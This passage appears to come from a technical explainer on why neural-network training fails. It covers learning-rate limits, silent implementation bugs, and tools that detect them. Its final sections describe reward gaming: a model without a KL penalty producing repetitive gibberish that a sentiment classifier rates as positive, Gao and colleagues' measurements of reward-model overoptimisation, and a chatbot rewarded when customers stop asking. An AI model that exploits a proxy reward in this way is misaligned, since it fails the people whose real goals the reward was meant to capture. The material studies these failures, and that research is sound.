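Cai and colleagues also trained models at learning rates well above the best one. At a peak rate of 0.04, the estimated limit was only about a tenth of the rate in use, so the quadratic calculation predicts rapid divergence. The models finished training without diverging, but their loss was higher than at the best rate. One likely reason is that Cai and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so a steep slope does not automatically cause a huge step.

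### The fractal border between success and failure

With a quadratic loss, a single limit separates the settings that succeed from those that fail. For real networks the border can be far more complicated. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) repeatedly trained a network with one hidden layer of 16 neurons, changing only the learning rates of its two layers. He mapped which combinations converged and which diverged, then magnified part of the border, doubling the magnification about 50 times. New detail kept appearing over more than ten orders of magnitude. He found the same in all six versions of the experiment, including one with small random batches and one in which he varied the average starting weight instead of a second learning rate.

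The border between settings that train and settings that fail can be fractal because each training step starts where the previous one ended. If the loss surface is bumpy, two almost identical learning rates take the weights to slightly different places with slightly different slopes. Later steps can enlarge the difference until one run converges and the other diverges. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) shows that adding a small cosine ripple to a simple loss is enough to cause this, provided the ripple makes the loss curve downwards in places.

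Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment with a small transformer of 95,973 weights that predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works. He varied two learning rates, one for the attention layers and one for everything else, and found a stable region with a ragged border. The border's fractal dimension was 1.98 in one area and about 1.54 in another, compared with 1 for a smooth line and 2 for a filled area. However, his definition of failure is broad, because it includes any run whose loss did not settle below a fixed level. One of his "divergent" models continued "To be or not to be" with a string of short words such as "the" and "that". Parts of his border may therefore separate good training from mediocre training.

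An engineer whose settings are well inside the stable region can ignore the fractal. Sohl-Dickstein saw it only at the border, in places he picked by hand, and he points out that some stretches of the border must be smooth. If the first layer's learning rate is tiny, for example, the network is effectively doing linear regression, so the limit can be calculated. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) describes a similar division in a small image classifier. Over a range of learning rates, the final sharpness was predictably close to 2/η, but at higher rates a tiny change could alter the result considerably.

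The best settings are often close to those at which training fails, as Sohl-Dickstein notes. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) reports that a family of image generators also did best at learning rates close to the highest stable one. An engineer who searches only for the lowest loss may therefore choose settings that, like Doyle's optimal controllers, have little margin for error.

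### Maps of learning rate and batch size

Language models train well across a fairly wide range of settings. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 models, varying the learning rate from about 0.0007 to 0.0078, an elevenfold range, and the batch size from about 33,000 to 4.2 million tokens, a 128-fold range. For each combination of model size and amount of data, the loss rose smoothly on either side of a minimum and changed little near it.

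Loss changes little near its minimum, so engineers can use quite different settings and get similar results. For a model with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training text, a formula that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 gives a learning rate of about 0.00035. The formula that Li and colleagues fitted to their own runs gives about 0.0016, nearly five times as much. The older formula, which also recommends a different batch size, led to a loss 0.95% above the lowest that Li and colleagues found for this model, while their own formula came within 0.09% of it.

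A 0.95% increase in loss is easy to miss, but under Kaplan's law a developer would need about 21% more computation to make up for it.

The map doesn't cover learning rates far outside the elevenfold range, where models might well diverge. Another published formula had come within 0.37% of the lowest loss on the billion-weight model. But Li and colleagues found that when there was little training text for the size of the model, the formula gave settings so far from the usual ones that training became unstable.

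Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, describe the shape of the bowl with a formula:

L(η) = L_min + C(log η − log η*)²

where η* is the best learning rate, L_min is the loss at that rate and C is a constant fitted to the results. Under this formula, a rate twice too high costs as much as a rate twice too low, and an error by a factor of four costs four times as much as an error by a factor of two. The symmetry can hold only near the best rate, since a high enough rate makes training diverge.

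The two groups disagree about how the best learning rate changes with the amount of training text. With ten times as much text, the formula of Li and colleagues doubles the learning rate, while that of Zhou and colleagues cuts it by more than half. Much of this difference probably comes from the batch size, which Li and colleagues increase with the amount of text and Zhou and colleagues keep at four million tokens. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) shows theoretically that some ways of increasing the batch size make the best learning rate rise with the amount of text. It also finds that many combinations of learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much each step continues the previous ones) are nearly optimal if engineers adjust all three together. An engineer who took the learning rate from one group and the batch size from the other could miss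 these combinations, even though each group's formula fits its own experiments.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Developers of large models usually have to choose settings by experimenting on small ones, but the best learning rate can change with size. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. With a learning rate of η, Adam changes each weight by roughly η per step, so if all n inputs are 1 and all the weights change in the same direction, the sum changes by about nη. With η = 0.001, that is 0.128 for 128 inputs and about 4.1 for 4,096. A learning rate that suits a narrow network may therefore be far too high for a wide one.

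The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, corrects for this. If a network becomes 32 times wider, μP divides the learning rate of its hidden layers by 32, so the sum again changes by about 0.128. It also adjusts the spread of the starting weights and the scale of the final layer. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) used these rules to copy settings tuned on small models to large ones. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a later account of the work, describes a transfer from a model with 40 million weights to one with 6.7 billion. The tuning used 7% as much compute as training the large model.

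The original μP rules cover width but not depth, batch size or length of training. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), for example, chose a learning rate for a small image classifier with 12 layers and used μP to transfer it to larger ones. The transfer worked well for three classifiers of similar depth. In a much deeper one, training accuracy was lower than with two other methods, and test accuracy stalled midway through training, then recovered as the learning rate fell. The steps were probably too large for the deep part of the network. *Don't be lazy* (2025) extends the rules to depth and reports using 12–34% less computation than the best earlier method. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends them further and applies them to a model with 7.2 billion weights.

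Even a well-extended version of μP may not give the best settings. Zhou and colleagues adapted μP to mixture-of-experts models and compared it with their own fitted formula. They trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens each. At both sizes, the models that used the formula scored clearly better on English and Chinese knowledge tests. Because the same team developed the formula and adapted μP, another team might get better results from μP. Both methods produced working models, so the choice affected their quality but not whether training succeeded.

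### Why the loss suddenly jumps

Some training runs go well for a long time before the loss suddenly jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. The cause can be an architectural mistake, as when signals grew too large in DeepSeek's model with a widened skip path, or a badly chosen learning rate schedule.

Developers normally start with a learning rate near zero and raise it gradually, a phase they call warmup. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) explains why a short warmup is risky. At the start of training, a language model's loss has high curvature, so the highest stable learning rate is low. The curvature then falls, but if the learning rate rises faster than the curvature falls, the loss spikes or stops improving for a while. A higher peak rate therefore needs a longer warmup. An engineer who responds to an early spike by lowering the learning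 rate for the whole run may be changing the wrong setting, because the original rate may be suitable later in training.

A spike can also come from changing settings partway through training. In experiments with a medium-sized version of NanoGPT, a small language model, *Musec* (2026) reports that the loss jumped with every optimiser tested near step 400, when the training program raised the learning rate by 52%, doubled the batch size and widened the stretch of text that attention could cover. Because all three changes happened together, the experiment does not show which caused the jump.

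The optimisers differed in how well they recovered. With the one that *Musec* proposes, the loss soon came back down. With Muon, an increasingly popular alternative to Adam, the loss fell slowly and ended substantially higher. MuonClip, a version of Muon that also restricts the attention weights, did better than Muon but kept oscillating. *Musec* ran this comparison at a high learning rate. At lower rates, all the methods did about equally well on the smallest model, so the new optimiser's advantage is mainly that it works over a wider range of learning rates.

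Counting loss spikes can make a run look more stable than it is. *EnergyCal* (2026) identifies spikes by comparing each loss with the median of the previous 101 losses. If the loss jumps and stays high, the median soon rises to match it, and later losses no longer count as spikes. *EnergyCal* therefore also reports the highest loss after warmup and the final loss.

### Why reinforcement learning is less forgiving

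Reinforcement learning can be sensitive to details that should hardly matter. Irpan found this with random seeds, and Henderson and colleagues found it with the scale of the reward. In 2025, several groups traced collapses in language model training to another such detail, the rounding of numbers.

Reinforcement learning for language models typically uses two programs, or engines. One generates answers quickly, and the other calculates how to change the weights. Both use the same weights and should assign the same probability to every token, but they organise the arithmetic differently and so round differently. These small differences build up over a long answer. If the engines' probabilities for each token differ by about 1%, in random directions, their probabilities for an 8,000-token answer will typically differ by a factor of about 2.4.

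This makes the updates wrong. The usual calculation assumes that the answers come from the distribution π that the training engine computes, but they come from the sampling engine's slightly different distribution μ. The standard correction, importance sampling, multiplies each answer's contribution by

π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. If the training engine considers an answer only half as probable as the sampling engine does, the answer counts half as much. But over thousands of tokens the ratio can become enormous, and a few answers then dominate the update. Engineers therefore often cap the ratio or discard answers for which it is too high.

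Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that the main cause of the mismatch between training and inference is BF16, the number format that most developers use. BF16 uses 8 of its 16 bits for scale and 7 for precision, so the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. The older FP16 format uses 5 bits for scale and 10 for precision, which brings the next number down to about 1.0010. In their measurements, FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

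They tested the two formats on 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights could already solve in 20–80% of attempts. Since the model sometimes solved each problem, a sound training method should eventually reach almost 100% accuracy. With BF16 and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, accuracy peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping the ratio for each token raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse.

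A different correction, which used the ratio for the whole answer and discarded extreme cases, kept BF16 training stable. However, the model learned slowly and reached only 95%, while a basic method with FP16 reached 99%. On a separate mathematics competition, the correction scored 34% and the FP16 method scored 39%. Both corrections also needed an extra calculation of the probabilities, which added about 25% to the computation for training. Training in BF16 but generating the answers with 32-bit numbers also prevented the collapse, but generation took almost three times as long.

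BF16 caused no comparable problem when the model was only answering questions. Before this training, Qi and colleagues tested the same model on a set of competition problems in three formats. It scored 50.4% with BF16, 50.6% with FP16 and 51.5% with 32-bit numbers. Testing the format only on the finished model would have shown that the model tolerates the rounding, but not whether training does.

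BF16 was also a sensible choice for pretraining. FP16 covers a much narrower range of sizes than BF16, so it can round very small gradients to zero and cannot represent numbers above about 66,000. Engineers can prevent this rounding to zero by multiplying the loss by a large number before backpropagation and dividing the gradients by the same number afterwards, but BF16 usually makes this unnecessary. By the time reinforcement learning begins, pretraining has established the typical sizes of the model's numbers, and precision matters more than range.

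Qi and colleagues also got better results with FP16 in several other models, including one with 14 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Rounding may not fully explain the collapses. Shortly before some of them, one engine gave a token a probability near 1 while the other gave it a probability near 0. Qi and colleagues suspect that something in the optimisation causes this gap, but they have not confirmed it. They also warn that FP16's limited range could cause numbers to overflow in extremely large models, where the fix may need further engineering.

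## Whether design errors can be noticed

An accountant can check a payroll program by working out one employee's pay by hand, but nobody knows in advance which weights a training program should produce or how low its loss should fall. People who build a new model also seldom have a correct version of the program to compare it with. Ordinary error messages help little, because a computer stops when a layer receives an array of the wrong shape, but not when the array has the right shape and the wrong numbers.

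*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case found at Amazon. While loading gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a training program swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in each of the model's 32 experts. The matrices were square, so the swapped versions still fitted. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the loss of about 12.2 that a model would have if it spread its probability evenly over 200,000 tokens. But the loss fell from there, and the run passed an automatic check for stable training.

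*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends checking that the loss starts at its expected value. This check catches some design errors immediately, but many others leave the initial loss looking normal.

### How training hides a bug

Karpathy's forgotten label swap, in which a program mirrors pictures of arrows but keeps the old labels, is easy to notice if nothing in the pictures shows which ones were mirrored. If the program mirrors half the pictures, half the arrows that point left are labelled "right", so the network can do no better than chance and its loss stays near 0.69. If the background shows which pictures were mirrored, the network can compensate, and the bug can't be noticed from the loss because it falls as it should.

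Another of his examples is an off-by-one error that can put the token a language model has to predict into its input. The model then only has to copy that token, so the loss looks better than it should. If this happens at every position, the loss drops almost to zero and somebody will become suspicious. If it happens at one position in 100 and the loss would otherwise be 2.00, the loss falls to about 1.98, which looks like a small improvement. The model can't copy the next token when it is in use, because that token doesn't exist yet.

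Karpathy uses backpropagation to look for leaks. He treats a single output, such as the prediction of token 5, as the loss and computes its gradient with respect to every input. The gradient should be zero for token 5 and everything after it. This test checks only the model, so it misses leaks in the code that prepares the text, such as pairing each token with itself as the right answer. To catch such errors, he decodes the numbers immediately before they enter the network and looks at them, which he says has saved him more times than he can count.

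A third bug affects only the hardest examples. Engineers often clip gradients, shortening any gradient longer than some limit c to length c, so that one unusual batch cannot change the weights too much. A programmer may clip the loss by mistake, replacing ℓ with the smaller of ℓ and c. The clipped loss is constant when ℓ is above c, so its gradient is zero. With c = 3, the network learns nothing from an example if it gives the right answer a probability below about 5%. Suppose the mushroom classifier gives a death cap a 2% chance of being poisonous. The loss should be 3.9, with a large gradient, but the program clips it to 3 and the example has no effect on the weights. Since death caps are rare, average accuracy barely falls.

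With c = 2, the same bug would be obvious in a ten-class classifier. The loss before training is about 2.30 on nearly every example, so there would be almost no gradient and the classifier wouldn't learn.

The BigGAN bug was similarly small. After normalisation, the network multiplies the signal by a factor γ, which should start near 1. In the public implementation, γ started near 0 because the code left out a line that adds 1 to it, and adding that 1 fixed the bug. If γ is 0.02, the signal shrinks to a fiftieth of its proper size, and so does the gradient that passes back through it. Training could raise γ, so the network still produced pictures. Such a problem is hard to detect from a GAN's loss, because the loss measures the generator's performance against a discriminator that is also learning.

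### How many bugs are silent

Karpathy writes that a misconfigured network will usually still train but work a bit worse. In counts of known bugs, such silent failures are less common. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 bugs that developers had fixed in four deep-learning frameworks, the software used to build training programs, in which 24.3% of the bugs gave wrong results without a crash. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, sorted 28 reports from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and found that nine were silent bugs, 13 raised an error message and six were questions rather than bugs.

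Both collections contain only bugs that somebody noticed, so they undercount silent ones. Wen and colleagues avoided part of this bias by searching systematically. In September and October 2026, they checked five recently released models in three training frameworks before Amazon's teams relied on them. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. In one case, the program omitted the end-of-reply token from the loss for GLM-5.3-Flash, so the model was never trained to stop. It still learned from the rest of each conversation, and the loss fell as usual.

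In another case, the loss looked normal even though most of the weights weren't changing. The program stored them in BF16, the coarse number format that caused trouble in reinforcement learning, and the learning rate was 0.000005. BF16 values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight of 0.01 that moves by 0.000005 rounds back to its old value. In a sample of weights that a step should have changed, 92% stayed the same.

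Most known silent errors come from code or hardware rather than from the choice of architecture or settings. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 88 with known causes, mainly from public bug reports. The user's code and the framework each accounted for 32%, and the rest came from mathematical operations, hardware, compilers (which translate a program into faster code) and other sources. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 116 such errors in the compiler of PyTorch, a framework many researchers use. One of them kept a language model called OLMo from converging. An engineer who sees a run fail like that would naturally suspect the learning rate, although the cause is in software the engineer didn't write or change.

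### BLOOM's drifting copies

The best-documented large case that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues discuss is BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models and the code to run them, trained it for three and a half months in 2022 on 384 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic. No single GPU could hold the model, so the program split the big layers among several. The normalisation layers are tiny, so each GPU in a group kept a full copy of them, and these copies were supposed to stay identical.

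The software had a bug that clipped the copied layers' gradient on the first GPU only. If the limit was 1 and the gradient had a length of 4, the first GPU used a gradient a quarter as long as the others did. The copies drifted apart a little whenever clipping applied.

Neither the loss nor the accuracy looked abnormal, because each GPU kept using its own copy of each layer and the surrounding layers learned alongside that copy. The mismatch between copies would matter when someone merged the pieces into one file and had to choose a single version of each layer. The developers noticed it by luck after ten days, while investigating something else. They then spent nine more days merging the weights and limiting the damage.

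Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model to measure the harm. Merging the copies raised the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. These figures can't be applied to BLOOM, but they indicate that the damage grows the longer the bug goes unnoticed.

### Errors after training has finished

Training cannot compensate for a mistake in the program that runs the finished model, because the weights no longer change. Such mistakes can still be hard to notice, since a language model usually writes fluently even when the program's arithmetic is slightly wrong.

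*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Google's Gemma 3 was asked to add up an order of sandwiches, crisps and biscuits. In both vLLM and a reference program, it correctly worked out the item costs as $15, $3 and $2. In the reference program, it then added these to get $20 and, with the fees, $29. In vLLM, it wrote "15 + 15 + 15 = 45" and ended at $100. The cause was a misuse of sliding-window attention, which restricts some layers to the most recent text. The error lowered the model's accuracy on one standard test by nearly 30%, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

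Gu and colleagues studied 70 resolved errors of this sort in vLLM and a rival program, SGLang. They attribute 30.6% of the causes to the program's general machinery, 25.5% to its implementation of the model, 24.5% to its fast low-level routines and 19.4% to numerical precision. (These shares don't correspond to whole numbers out of 70, so some errors probably had more than one cause.) In the precision cases, the code had no logical mistakes, and rounding alone made the answers worse. The most common symptom, at 43.8%, was a lower benchmark score with text that looked fine.

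### Testing a model on one batch

A popular test before a long training run is to train the network on a few examples, perhaps only two, until it has memorised them. Karpathy reasons that if the loss doesn't reach its minimum, there must be a bug. But a network can pass this test and still have a bug, because its last few layers can memorise two photographs even if the gradient never reaches the earlier ones.

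Gwardys measured how much this test misses. He took 103 working models from standard libraries and inserted 17 kinds of silent bug, one at a time, which gave 1,411 faulty models. He counted a bug as detected only if the test raised an alarm on the faulty model and passed the same model without the bug. Checking whether a model could memorise one batch detected 24% of the bugs. A monitor that tracked the loss, gradients and weights over 100 training steps detected 43%. His own tool, torchtest2, detected 78% by running 18 small checks on one batch, which typically takes about a second.

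| Inserted bug | Memorising one batch | Training monitor | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of zero | 89% | 77% | 96% |
| Gradient cut off halfway through the network | 0% | 76% | 96% |
| Examples in a batch mixed together | 0% | 1% | 65% |
| Instruction to ignore blank padding has no effect | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Starting weights ten times too large | 0% | 18% | 10% |
| Random switching-off of neurons continues after training | 0% | 2% | 3% |

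The last row is slightly unfair to torchtest2, which gave at least a warning in 73% of those cases.

One of its checks found a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in a widely used library. The check replaces one picture in a batch and tests whether the predictions for the others change. They should not, but in GCViT they did. The model divides each picture into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole picture. If a batch has two pictures, A and B, with two windows each, the windows are in the order A, A, B, B, but the code supplied the summaries in the order A, B, A, B, so half the windows received a summary of the wrong picture. Training and accuracy curves would not have revealed the bug, because nobody has curves from a correct GCViT to compare them with.

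The 78% is probably far too high for the bugs that people encounter in practice. Gwardys chose the inserted bugs himself, and all of them can in principle be detected from a model and one batch. He also examined 18 real silent errors published by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, and judged that no such test could detect 15 of them. Those 15 were in the training loop, the data loading, the communication between GPUs or the compiler. Six of the nine silent bugs from Stack Overflow were also undetectable this way, for similar reasons. Checking the model is quick and worth doing, but most of these real errors were in the code around it.

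### Rules taken from programs that work

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck to cover that surrounding code by monitoring a training program while it runs. It first records what happens in well-tested example programs and extracts rules that always hold in them, along with the conditions under which each rule applies. One rule is that the optimiser's step must change the weights. Another is that weights held in full by every GPU must be identical across GPUs. The second rule would have exposed BLOOM's bug almost immediately, since in a reproduction clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck raised an alarm at the third. A difference of 0.00000001 in one number is enough to trigger the alarm.

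In a test on 20 real errors, TrainCheck detected 18 within one training step of the error taking effect. Several methods that look for jumps, stalls or odd values in the loss and similar measures detected two combined, both in models that had stopped learning. This supports Karpathy's warning about relying on the loss, although the 20 errors included the BLOOM bug that had inspired TrainCheck.

In one of the two misses, the program miscalculated the total number of steps and stopped training too early. Every step it did take was correct, and TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary variables such as a step count. In the other, the program damaged the copy of the model it saved to disk, but the model in memory was fine.

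TrainCheck also cannot detect a poor choice that the program implements correctly, and Jiang, Zhou and colleagues explicitly exclude unsuitable settings from its scope. For example, a learning rate five times too low breaks no rule, because the optimiser still changes the weights at every step.

### Comparing with a trusted version

If a correct version of the program exists, engineers can give both versions the same weights and data and compare the results. The simplest way is to train both and plot the losses. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *TTrace* with a bug that made a model look up the wrong entries for some tokens when several GPUs shared the vocabulary. The losses differed by 3% only after about 4,000 steps, which took six hours and 40 minutes. Smaller differences are hard to interpret because correct runs also differ from one another. Wen and colleagues cite a finding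 that identical training runs, even with the same random seed, differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points, so a bug that lowers accuracy by one point could go unnoticed.

TTrace instead compares the intermediate results of a single step, and found the same bug in 54 seconds. It runs a simple version of the model on one GPU and the full program on several, then compares what each layer computes. The results never match exactly because the two programs round differently. To estimate how large a difference to expect, TTrace runs the simple version again with its input altered by about one rounding error. Jiang, Fu and colleagues show mathematically that, in a well-behaved network, such an error should grow only in proportion to the number of layers. In the cases they plotted, the error stayed around the size of one rounding error, while the bugs caused differences about 100 times as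 large.

A mistake in the first layer changes the output of every layer after it, so TTrace can also overwrite the input of every layer with the same numbers in both programs. Only the faulty layer then gives a different output. TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that Jiang, Fu and colleagues tested it on, and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a framework that several large companies use.

Wen and colleagues rely on the same idea for much of their scan. For each group of weights they compare the gradient g with a reference gradient g_ref from an independent program:

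s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

A program fails the check if s is more than four times the ordinary numerical noise. The highest s was 3.44 times the noise among programs without known faults, and the lowest was 4.35 times among faulty programs that failed the check. The second figure leaves out any faulty program that passed, so it doesn't show that the check catches every fault.

Comparing individual parts of training with a reference was much better at finding silent problems than watching whole runs. These comparisons were the first to reveal 29 of the 32 silent problems. Whole runs were the first to reveal 21 problems, only one of which was silent. Whole runs are good at exposing failures that need many steps or long texts, such as running out of memory.

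The method works only if a reference implementation exists and is correct. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no independent implementation when Wen and colleagues tested it, so they could not judge its layers. For the other models they used Hugging Face's code, as Gu and colleagues did for Gemma 3. But Gwardys found errors in that library's code for three older models, YOSO, MRA and CPM-Ant. The code ignores the mask that marks padding, so adding blank tokens changes the models' predictions. Comparison with this code would not reveal the same error in another implementation.

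### When every check passes

These methods all test whether a program carries out its design, not whether the design is what people need. The help-desk chatbot rewarded whenever a customer stops asking could pass every test, because its gradients would match the reference, its copies would stay identical, and its reward would rise.

Even with a sound objective and a correct program, a training process can be underspecified, meaning that many functions score equally well on the usual test and the process does not determine which of them it will produce. The usual test uses examples set aside from the same collection as the training data, so it shares any peculiarities of that collection.

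Suppose engineers train the mushroom classifier twice, changing only the random seed, on photographs in which every poisonous mushroom lies on a white table. One network may learn to rely mainly on gills and stems, and the other mainly on the table. On 1,000 test photographs from the same collection, each gets 970 right. On 1,000 photographs taken in a forest, the first gets 950 right. The second calls every mushroom edible because none lies on a white table. If 100 of the 1,000 are poisonous, it still gets 900 right but misses every poisonous one.

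Neither training run has a bug, so comparing it with a reference would not help. The engineers need a stress test, made up of examples that deliberately differ from the training data. Qiu and colleagues' experiment is a real case in which only such a test could tell the models apart. Its language models with and without an attention gate differed in architecture, not just in seed, yet they did about equally well until the texts were longer than those they had been trained for.

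GCViT's bug and the ignored padding were each discovered when somebody changed something that should have made no difference. The person who writes a stress test has to think of such a change first. A tester who hasn't noticed the white tables, for example, has no particular reason to photograph a death cap on grass.

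## How training turns an error in the objective into behaviour

Training moves a model towards the outputs that score best under its objective, so a designer can often predict the effect of a wrong objective by working out which outputs those are. Sometimes they are only slightly worse than the right ones, but they can also be outputs nobody wanted, which become more common with more training.

### Blurred pictures from squared error

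Suppose an image model has to fill in a hidden pixel at the edge of a cat's whisker. The pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the loss is the squared difference between the model's output a and the true value. The expected loss is

½a² + ½(1 − a)² = (a − ½)² + ¼

which is lowest at a = ½. Grey has an expected loss of 0.25, while black and white each have an expected loss of 0.5. The model therefore learns to output grey, although the real pixel is never grey. Squared error always favours the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. If a whisker could lie in any of five places, the model draws a faint smear across all five.

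The blur caused by squared error is mild because it appears only where the model is uncertain. If a pixel is 95% likely to be white and otherwise black, the best output is 0.95, which looks almost white. More training doesn't make the blur worse, since the loss is already lowest at the average. Squared error is the right choice for a forecaster who wants the average of tomorrow's possible temperatures.

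Designers who want sharp pictures can choose another loss, such as a GAN's, where the discriminator would learn to recognise smeared whiskers as fake. Language models avoid the problem because they output a probability for every token. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to come next, the model can give each 50% and then pick one.

### The reversed reward at OpenAI

A bug at OpenAI had a much worse effect. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to continue book excerpts in a cheerful tone. Human raters chose the most positive and happy of four continuations of each excerpt, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative.

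For a given excerpt, training was supposed to raise the expected reward minus the usual KL penalty:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

The sum runs over all possible continuations y, π is the model in training and ρ is the reference model. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. So the ideal model takes the probability that ρ gave each text, multiplies it by exp(r/β) and rescales. Real training may stop short of this. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap after two million practice continuations, which longer training largely closed.

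Suppose ρ gives an explicit text a probability of 0.01 and an ordinary one 0.99, the rewards are −5 and 0, and β = 0.5. Training with the correct signs multiplies the explicit text's weight by exp(−10), which reduces its probability to about one in two million. If a bug reverses the sign of r, the factor becomes exp(10), or about 22,000. The explicit text then has a weight of 220 and the ordinary one 0.99, so the explicit text's probability rises to about 99.6%.

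Ziegler and colleagues report that a bug introduced while reorganising their code reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured text that human raters would score low. The raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the excerpt it was given. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest letting raters stop a run, as Toyota's workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

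### Which reversed signs produce gibberish

Each of the objective's two terms can have either sign, which gives four combinations. We can compare them using a random string of tokens with a reward of 0 and a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under ρ. As long as the KL term still works as a penalty, the string stays extremely improbable whichever sign r has.

If a bug reverses the KL term, the objective pays the model for moving away from ρ. The best policy is then to write one text every time, because the reversed objective is a convex function of the probabilities and has its maximum at an extreme. Always writing y scores

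r(y) + β log(1/ρ(y))

With β = 0.5, this is about 0 for the ordinary text, −2.7 for the explicit text and 34.5 for the random string. If the bug also reverses r, the explicit text scores 7.3, still far below the random string.

| Quantity that training raises | Best-scoring behaviour |
|---|---|
| r − β KL (intended) | Fluent text of the kind people rated best |
| −r − β KL | Fluent text of the kind people rated worst |
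| r + β KL | Gibberish |
| −r + β KL | Gibberish |

This seems to conflict with the published account. Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug reversed the sign of the reward, which would usually produce incoherent text, but that it "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". Taken literally, their description matches the last row of the table, so the model should have written gibberish.

The account makes sense if "the reward" means the combined quantity R = r − β log(π/ρ), which their program passed to the learning algorithm. Reversing R alone gives −r + β KL and produces gibberish, as they say. If the same bug also reversed the penalty inside R, the two reversals of the penalty cancel out:

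−(r + β KL) = −r − β KL

This is the second row, which matches what the model did. A video script that Writer posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the same explanation in everyday language, but only as a plausible one, because OpenAI has never published the exact details.

The incident only partly supports the argument that a faulty system would be too incompetent to be dangerous. Two of the three wrong combinations produce gibberish, which fits the argument. In the third, the bug left the model fluent and the reward model still able to judge text. The reward model even had to be good at recognising explicit text, because otherwise the reversed training would have pushed the model towards something else.

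The incident doesn't show how common such bugs are or that they would go unnoticed for long. The continuations were 24 tokens long, and anyone who read a few would have seen the problem. The output was what Ziegler and colleagues call "maximally bad" only by the standards of the instructions for one writing task.

### True reward that rises and then falls

Even when every sign in the objective is correct, training can produce gibberish if nothing keeps the model close to the original. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty from a run that rewarded positive sentiment, the model answered every excerpt with strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The sentiment classifier that supplied the reward rated this output 99.97% likely to be positive. It had been trained on real reviews, so its training presumably never required it to distinguish enthusiasm from nonsense.

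Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this kind of failure develops. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with six billion weights in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They had this model label pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on the labels to predict its preferences. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the true reward.

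They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. With d = √KL as the distance from the starting model, these formulas fitted the true reward:

- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In both formulas the true reward rises to a peak and then falls. The peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

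Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The true reward under best-of-n sampling then peaks at 1, when d = 2 and the KL divergence is 4. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching the peak takes about 148 answers. Choosing among 60,000 answers lowers the true reward to about 0.66, even though it raises the proxy's score. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the true reward under best-of-n using results for n up to 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

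Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues think the later fall happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

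In one set of experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't increase the true reward at any given distance from the starting model. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. This result may depend heavily on the training settings.

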